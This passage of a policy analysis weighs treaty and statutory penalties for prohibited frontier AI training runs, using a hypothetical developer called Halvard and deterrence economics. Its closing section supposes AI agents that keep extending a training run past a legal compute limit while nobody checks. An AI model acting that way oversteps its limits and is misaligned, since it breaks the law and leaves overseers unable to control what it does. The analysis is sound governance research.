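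After finding the building, inspectors would need to learn what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator described it honestly. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does. Slow cables between the chips could therefore let a company serve its customers but not train a new model. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, Article VII of the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch them off, even if nobody has proved that the operator broke a rule or intended to.

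This evidence is about places and machines, so it suits duties on states and on the companies that operate data centres. A state controls its borders and can send in the police, and an operator controls the building and its records, so either can let inspectors in, and a refusal is immediately obvious. A power meter might show that a cluster ran at full load for three months, but not which manager approved the run or whether the engineers knew its total size. To convict an individual, prosecutors would need internal messages, access logs or a witness.

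The company that operates a data centre may not be the one developing AI there. Scholefield and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and report how much computing each customer uses. This would make the operator responsible for knowing who is renting the chips. The MIRI draft allows foreign inspectors more limited access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, so a state's own secret project could be among the hardest to detect. A duty that applied only to companies would not cover such a project.

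Chip monitoring also misses research that needs little computing power. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that using existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. By late 2026, however, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. Inspectors would then need to know what a finished model was being used for, which is much harder than detecting a training run.

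### Pearce's lessons from the International Criminal Court

None of these treaty drafts gives an international body the power to fine a company or try a person. Pearce argued in 2025 that a treaty on dangerous AI should include some penalty for non-compliance, and that drafters should look to the International Criminal Court for ways to enforce it.

He thinks drafters could adopt complementarity almost unchanged. The rule would matter most when a government was protecting its own leading developer, because an international body could then take over the case.

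Pearce also recommends the cooperation rules in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, which require member states to help the court, for example by collecting evidence and freezing assets. An AI case might involve a company in one country, its data centre in another and its engineers in a third, so an investigator who could not compel help from all three might learn very little. But Part 9 also lets a state withhold evidence that concerns its national security. A government could claim this of evidence about almost any frontier model, so an AI treaty would need a narrower exception.

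He also argues that supporters of an AI treaty should expect the same complaints about sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy that supporters of the court have had to answer. The MIRI agreement would be especially open to such complaints, because it lets two countries supervise everyone else.

Pearce doubts that governments would accept such a court for AI, and also notes that the court tries individuals, whereas AI rules would mostly concern companies. People may also reasonably regard genocide as far more heinous than exceeding a limit on AI development. These are good reasons not to copy the court, but an AI agreement could still borrow its procedures. Complementarity and compulsory cooperation could support administrative fines on companies just as well as criminal trials.

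### Withdrawal

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most did have provisions for states that wanted to leave early. Several arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Both Miotti and the MIRI team use this formula.

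Finke recommends that an agreement on computing limits last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A fixed term is easy to verify, but Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to end could spend the final years preparing to expand.

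A state could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider caught up. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. One precedent for leaving it out is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and allowed no exit before the end of 1936.

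The MIRI agreement makes withdrawal much harder. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It can still face protective actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. They also point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

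A four-month notice period would let a worried government react quickly to a rival, while twelve months would give the remaining members longer to respond to a government that wanted to race ahead. A state that thought its rivals were cheating would be unlikely to spend a year dismantling its own hardware, so the stricter terms might deter it from joining or lead it to break the agreement openly.

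If the United States passed a law against large training runs and then left the treaty, the law would still bind companies and engineers until Congress repealed it. Any obligations they had only under the treaty would end when their country left.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September 2026 that proposes the harshest penalties for individuals. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported on 23 September that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

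*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, directs the penalties at "any person or entity" that attempts to violate or circumvent the prohibition or the pause. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

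An engineer and a chief executive could therefore both face prison for the same project, and their employer could be dissolved. Cappelletti reports that the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases", so the maximum sentence would depend on the offence as well as on who committed it. The bill would be fairer to junior staff if prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew the project was prohibited and played a significant part in it.

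Dissolution is a blunt penalty that removes a company's legal structure but leaves its expertise intact, as the break-up of IG Farben showed. Dissolving a subsidiary set up for one training run would have little effect on the developer that owned it. Dissolving a large developer would also punish employees and customers who had nothing to do with the violation, and prosecutors might hesitate to ask for it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a 2002 criminal conviction that the US Supreme Court overturned three years later. Fines would give prosecutors an option between dissolution and no penalty. The bill addresses the technology separately by having the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

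Sanders argues that people should not build a system that could become smarter than them and act outside their control. Cappelletti reports that some employees of AI companies agree, including two at companies whose staff could be imprisoned under the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on the result. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe.

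Critics object to how much the bill covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors' definition supports this concern because it includes a system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would not call a system superintelligent if it only matched humans. A person facing 20 years in prison needs to know in advance what the law forbids. The MIRI draft avoids much of this uncertainty by counting operations, which a developer can calculate before starting a run.

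The Sanders-Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but its domestic ban would not depend on reaching one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country, though he supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, possibly for several years. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

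Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Congress under Republican control, which has struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules.

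## The three choices compared on one prohibited training run

How well a treaty works depends partly on how the party it binds responds to the threat of a penalty. A hypothetical case shows how states, firms and engineers might respond differently.

Halvard, an AI developer, has its headquarters in a state that has joined a treaty banning training runs above 10^25 operations. It owns a subsidiary, Halvard Compute, in a host state that has not joined. The subsidiary operates a data centre there with rented chips and has only $200 million in assets of its own. Halvard uses the data centre for a run of 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the limit.

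Halvard's research director, a citizen of the home state, approves the run from headquarters. Twelve engineers carry it out. Four are home-state citizens who control the run from headquarters. The other eight work at the data centre; three come from another member state and five are citizens of the host state.

### When a penalty deters

Economists who study deterrence usually start with three quantities: the offender's expected gain (G), the penalty (F), and the probability that the authorities detect the offence and collect the penalty (p). An offender who cares only about expected profit will hold back only if pF is greater than G. If the authorities have a one-in-four chance of detecting the training run and collecting the penalty, the penalty must be more than four times the gain.

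Anthropic's finances illustrate the amounts involved, although no such limit applies to the company. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and a fine of 3%, the EU's maximum for providers of general-purpose models, would be about $2 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine is only about $0.5 billion.

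The possible gain is much larger. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). A run that raised this value by 1% would be worth $15 billion to shareholders, about thirty times the expected fine.

The size of the fine also depends on the year, because the EU calculates it from turnover in the preceding financial year and Anthropic is growing fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and four quarters at that rate would make the same 3% fine about $170 million.

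Suppose Halvard is the size of Anthropic and also expects to gain $15 billion. The treaty could let the authorities take away the gain as well as fine Halvard, for example by making it delete the model. Halvard would then profit only if it escaped detection, so it would hold back if the expected fine, pF, were greater than the expected gain, (1 − p)G.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if Halvard keeps the gain | Fine needed if Halvard also loses the gain |
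|---|---|---|
| 25% | $60 billion | $45 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| 75% | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| 90% | $16.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

A $2 billion fine would be enough only if the chance of detection were 90% and Halvard also lost the gain. Good monitoring and an order to delete the model would therefore do more than a tenfold increase in the fine. In practice, Halvard would keep some of the gain, because its staff would remember what they had learned. But it would also have costs the table leaves out, such as lost customers and licences.

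### Offenders who cannot pay

Raising a fine also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the offender can pay. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and spend too little on safety.

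Halvard Compute is in this position. A $60 billion fine on the subsidiary would have the same effect as a $200 million fine, which has an expected cost of $50 million at a one-in-four chance of detection. The treaty would therefore have to make the parent pay. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. A parent with that much available could pay $60 billion, although Anthropic also had spending commitments of about $895 billion. But if the run were expected to raise the parent's value by 10%, the necessary fine would be $600 billion, about four times the $146.6 billion.

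One remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance before they start. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but can increase it if they cannot. Insurers could measure computation in a data centre more easily than they could judge a company's safety culture. But insurance that paid a fine for a deliberate breach would defeat the purpose of the fine. A large deposit, which the company would lose if it exceeded the limit, would avoid this problem. It would also keep out smaller developers, which Shavell recognises as a disadvantage of asset requirements generally.

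### Punishing employees as well as firms

Punishing a company may not be enough, even though it can discipline its own staff. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) uses a numerical example to show why. An accident would cause $500,000 of harm, and taking care lowers an employee's chance of causing one from 4% to 1%. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 but reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile.

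Suppose the firm's harshest penalty is to withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Being careless adds a 3% risk of losing that pay, an average cost of about $970. Carelessness saves the employee $2,000, so the threat doesn't deter it, even though the firm must pay for all the harm. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, carelessness costs the employee about $4,000 on average, and the employee takes care.

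Employees will demand higher pay for the risk of being fined, so the firm bears part of the fine indirectly. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the firm's own liability to reflect this. They add that prison can deter people who could not afford a large enough fine, if its cost to society is low enough.

The example concerns accidents that the firm wants to prevent. But Halvard wants the run to happen, so it would reward the engineers instead of disciplining them. The state's penalty would have to outweigh Halvard's rewards.

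Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain why punishing individuals alone often fails to deter deliberate wrongdoing. Employees may not have enough money to pay the penalty, investigating them is expensive for the state, and they may not respond rationally to the threat. A firm can often identify the wrongdoer more cheaply than the government can. But a firm that is liable for everything its staff do has a reason not to monitor them, because it may uncover evidence that leads to its own punishment.

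They therefore recommend a heavy penalty for the firm, reduced if it monitors its staff, investigates and reports what it finds. Even a firm that did all this would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a breach that caused $1 billion of harm and had a one-in-four chance of detection, that would be $4 billion. The formula is hard to apply to a prohibited run that has not yet harmed anyone, so a treaty might have to base the fine on the developer's gain instead.

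In a model by the economist Pommey, by contrast, the regulator should put the whole penalty on the principal, such as a company, if its agent might be unable to pay. The two results are compatible because Pommey's model concerns monetary penalties, while Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punishing employees depends on the state being able to collect more money from them than the firm can, or to imprison them.

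### What research on corporate crime has found

The evidence on whether penalties deter corporate crime is weak. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), identified 265 eligible studies and called their overall findings "inconclusive". It calculated 25 average effects of laws, penalties and regulation. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four of the 25 were statistically significant. Punitive sanctions had no consistent effect on individuals or companies.

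Combinations of measures did better. Their average correlation with less offending was about 0.1 for both individuals and companies, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. These averages came from only five results for individuals and six for companies. Studies with weaker methods tended to find more deterrence, so even this small effect may be an overestimate. Simpson and colleagues also found a hint that punishing companies works better than punishing individuals for financial crimes, but they thought it too early to draw conclusions from such comparisons.

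*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, again found that mixed measures had the most consistent effect. It suggested that regular inspections, combined with cooperation or education, may substantially reduce corporate offending. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which grades such reviews, has low confidence in this analysis but high confidence in the earlier one by Simpson and colleagues.

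Most of this research concerns offences such as pollution and price-fixing, where regulators deal with many firms over many years. A treaty on frontier training would cover only a few companies, and they could gain far more by breaking the rules. The reviews give some support for frequent inspections of data centres, but they cannot show how large a fine would stop Halvard.

### A duty on the state

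The home state's liability depends on what it promised. If it promised only that no prohibited run would take place on its territory, it could argue that the run took place in the host state, although four engineers controlled it from headquarters. If it promised to prevent such runs by its companies anywhere, it is in breach. If it promised only due diligence, the other members might point out that it had allowed Halvard to export thousands of advanced chips to a subsidiary with no customers and had never asked what they were for.

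The host state has no obligations under the treaty. Members can refuse to sell it more chips, but they cannot demand access to the data centre.

The main advantage of binding the home state is speed. The state's police can enter Halvard's headquarters, its courts can order the parent to stop the run, and its regulators can freeze the company's money. They could do this during the run, whereas a trial would probably begin after the model was finished. Neither an international court nor a foreign regulator could act as quickly without the home state's help.

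But the home state may also want the model, which could bring it military power and tax revenue. It too will weigh those gains against the penalty, which might be a trade sanction that also reduces the other members' exports. If the home state were the United States or China, the others might decide that punishing it would cost them too much. A duty on the state therefore works best when the government doesn't want the run anyway, for example because it fears that a rival will respond with one of its own.

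### A duty on the firm

A rule addressed to firms has to specify which part of Halvard it binds. Halvard Compute carried out the run, but it is under the host state's jurisdiction and cannot pay a large fine. Its parent supplied the code, directed the work and will own the model. If the treaty treats the group as one company, as EU competition law often does, the home state's courts can penalise the parent without the host state's cooperation.

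Halvard would receive most of the gain and keep most of the records, which is a good reason to make it liable. The prosecution would have to prove only that the group exceeded the limit, not which manager knew the total. Halvard could also prevent another run more cheaply than any government, for instance by programming its systems to stop at 10^25 operations.

At a one-in-four chance of detection, deterring Halvard would require a $60 billion fine, but most legislatures have set far lower limits. The home state might also hesitate to impose such a fine on a company it considered important to national security. Arlen and Kraakman also point out that in a company with many shareholders, managers bear much of the burden of monitoring but do not directly pay the company's fines. Halvard's chief executive might gain more from a successful model than he or she would lose if the company were fined.

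#### Rewarding a company that reports itself

Suppose Halvard's directors discover the run after it finishes. If they say nothing, they have a one-in-four chance of a $60 billion fine, an expected cost of $15 billion. If they report the run, they are certain to be fined, so they will report it only if the reduced fine is below $15 billion.

With this discount, a company could train the model, report itself, pay $10 billion and keep a gain of $15 billion. A treaty that reduced fines for self-reporting would therefore also have to require the company to give up the model.

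#### The French text of 1998

Halvard would probably escape conviction under an AI treaty that copied the French text of 3 July 1998. The research director could protect the company by moving to the host state before trial. If Halvard's board had approved "additional overseas capacity" without mentioning the limit, prosecutors might also fail to prove the company's explicit consent. The text exempted charities and government laboratories, so either could train the same model without corporate liability.

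Rai (2020), in *Establishing Corporate Criminal Liability for Crimes Against Humanity*, rejects the requirement to convict an individual before convicting the company, because responsibility in large corporations is so diffuse. He would let courts punish a company for a culture or practice of disregarding serious crimes. Prosecutors could then rely on evidence that Halvard had chosen a host state outside the treaty and told staff not to record the total computation.

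Rai's approach would close the largest gap in the French text. But for a numerical limit, it would be simpler to hold the company liable whenever it exceeded the limit and consider evidence about its culture only when setting the penalty.

### A duty on the engineers

Whether a state can prosecute the engineers depends on their nationality and location. The home state can prosecute the research director and the four engineers at headquarters for what they did on its territory. The three engineers from another member state are liable only if that state's law covers its citizens abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons. The five host-state citizens have broken no law where they live, but they might be arrested if they travelled to a member state whose law covers what foreigners do abroad.

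The advantage of this approach is that engineers have much less to gain than their employer. If each engineer expects a $300,000 bonus from the run and the chance of detection is one in four, a penalty worth more than $1.2 million would outweigh the bonus. This is a tiny fraction of the fine needed to deter Halvard, and most people would consider a prison sentence much worse than a penalty of that size. If enough engineers refused, Halvard could not complete the run, no matter how much it expected to earn.

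Halvard could respond by raising the bonus. Paying twelve engineers $10 million each would cost $120 million, less than 1% of its expected gain. It could also promise to reimburse their fines, as companies often do for their managers, unless the treaty prohibited this. Money is less effective against the threat of prison, but Halvard could avoid that by replacing the seven engineers from member states with host-state citizens. The research director would then be the only person involved whom a member state could easily arrest.

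Harsh sentences also have side effects. Arlen and Kraakman note that when a penalty is very severe and detection is rare, innocent people may plead guilty rather than risk a trial. They add that states need to keep their heaviest penalties for the worst offences. If an engineer faced 20 years in prison for exceeding the limit by 1%, the law would give that engineer no further reason not to exceed it by 300%.

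Polinsky and Shavell's approach would be fairer to junior staff. They would make the firm pay no matter what precautions its employees took, but punish employees only if they failed to take proper care. An engineer who checked the planned total and reported that it was too high would be safe from prosecution, but Halvard would still have to pay if it went ahead with the run.

Changing one fact at a time shows how much each design depends on the details.

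| Changed fact | Duty on states | Duty on firms | Duty on engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvard moves its headquarters to the host state before the run | Members answer only for what happens on their territory or under their control | Members can reach only Halvard's assets and sales in their countries | Citizens of member states may still be liable |
| A ministry's laboratory carries out the run | The run is the state's own act | The laboratory may be exempt, as in the French text | Staff are liable unless the treaty exempts people acting for a state |
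| All the engineers are host-state citizens who work there | No change | No change | Only the research director is easy to reach |
| Nobody decides to exceed the limit, but an AI system does so | No change if the state promised a result | No change if liability does not depend on fault | Nobody may be guilty if the offence requires knowledge |

### When AI writes the code

The possibility in the last row has become more realistic as laboratories have automated their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in January that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI wrote all of their code.

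AI has also taken over some of the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents did a safety research project, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Because Claude did not lead about three-quarters of the work, rules on people remain relevant.

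Automation makes refusal less powerful. If Halvard needed only two engineers instead of twelve, it could more easily find people willing to take the risk, and the others could do little to stop the run by resigning. An AI agent might also refuse to help, but Halvard could try to retrain it or use a different model. The state cannot deter the agent with fines or prison because the agent has no money or liberty to lose.

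It also becomes harder to prove what people knew. Suppose the research director tells a group of agents to train the best model they can in three months. The agents keep extending the run, and it passes the limit while nobody is checking the total. An engineer who never read the code might truthfully say they did not know. Automated checks might not prevent this. Anthropic uses Claude to review every proposed change to its code, but according to The Next Web, an analysis found that the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website.

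A rule on engineers could still work if it applied to the people who control the chips, whether or not they write any code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories measure how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. At Halvard, such records would show who had given the agents access to the data centre and whether that person had set a limit.

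The treaty could require this person to set a limit below 10^25 operations before any agent starts work, and make failure to do so an offence. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the person knew what the agents later did. But if only one person had this duty, Halvard would only have to persuade or replace that person. Requiring a second approval from an inspector whom Halvard did not employ would make this harder, but the inspector would need access to a data centre in a state that had not joined the treaty.
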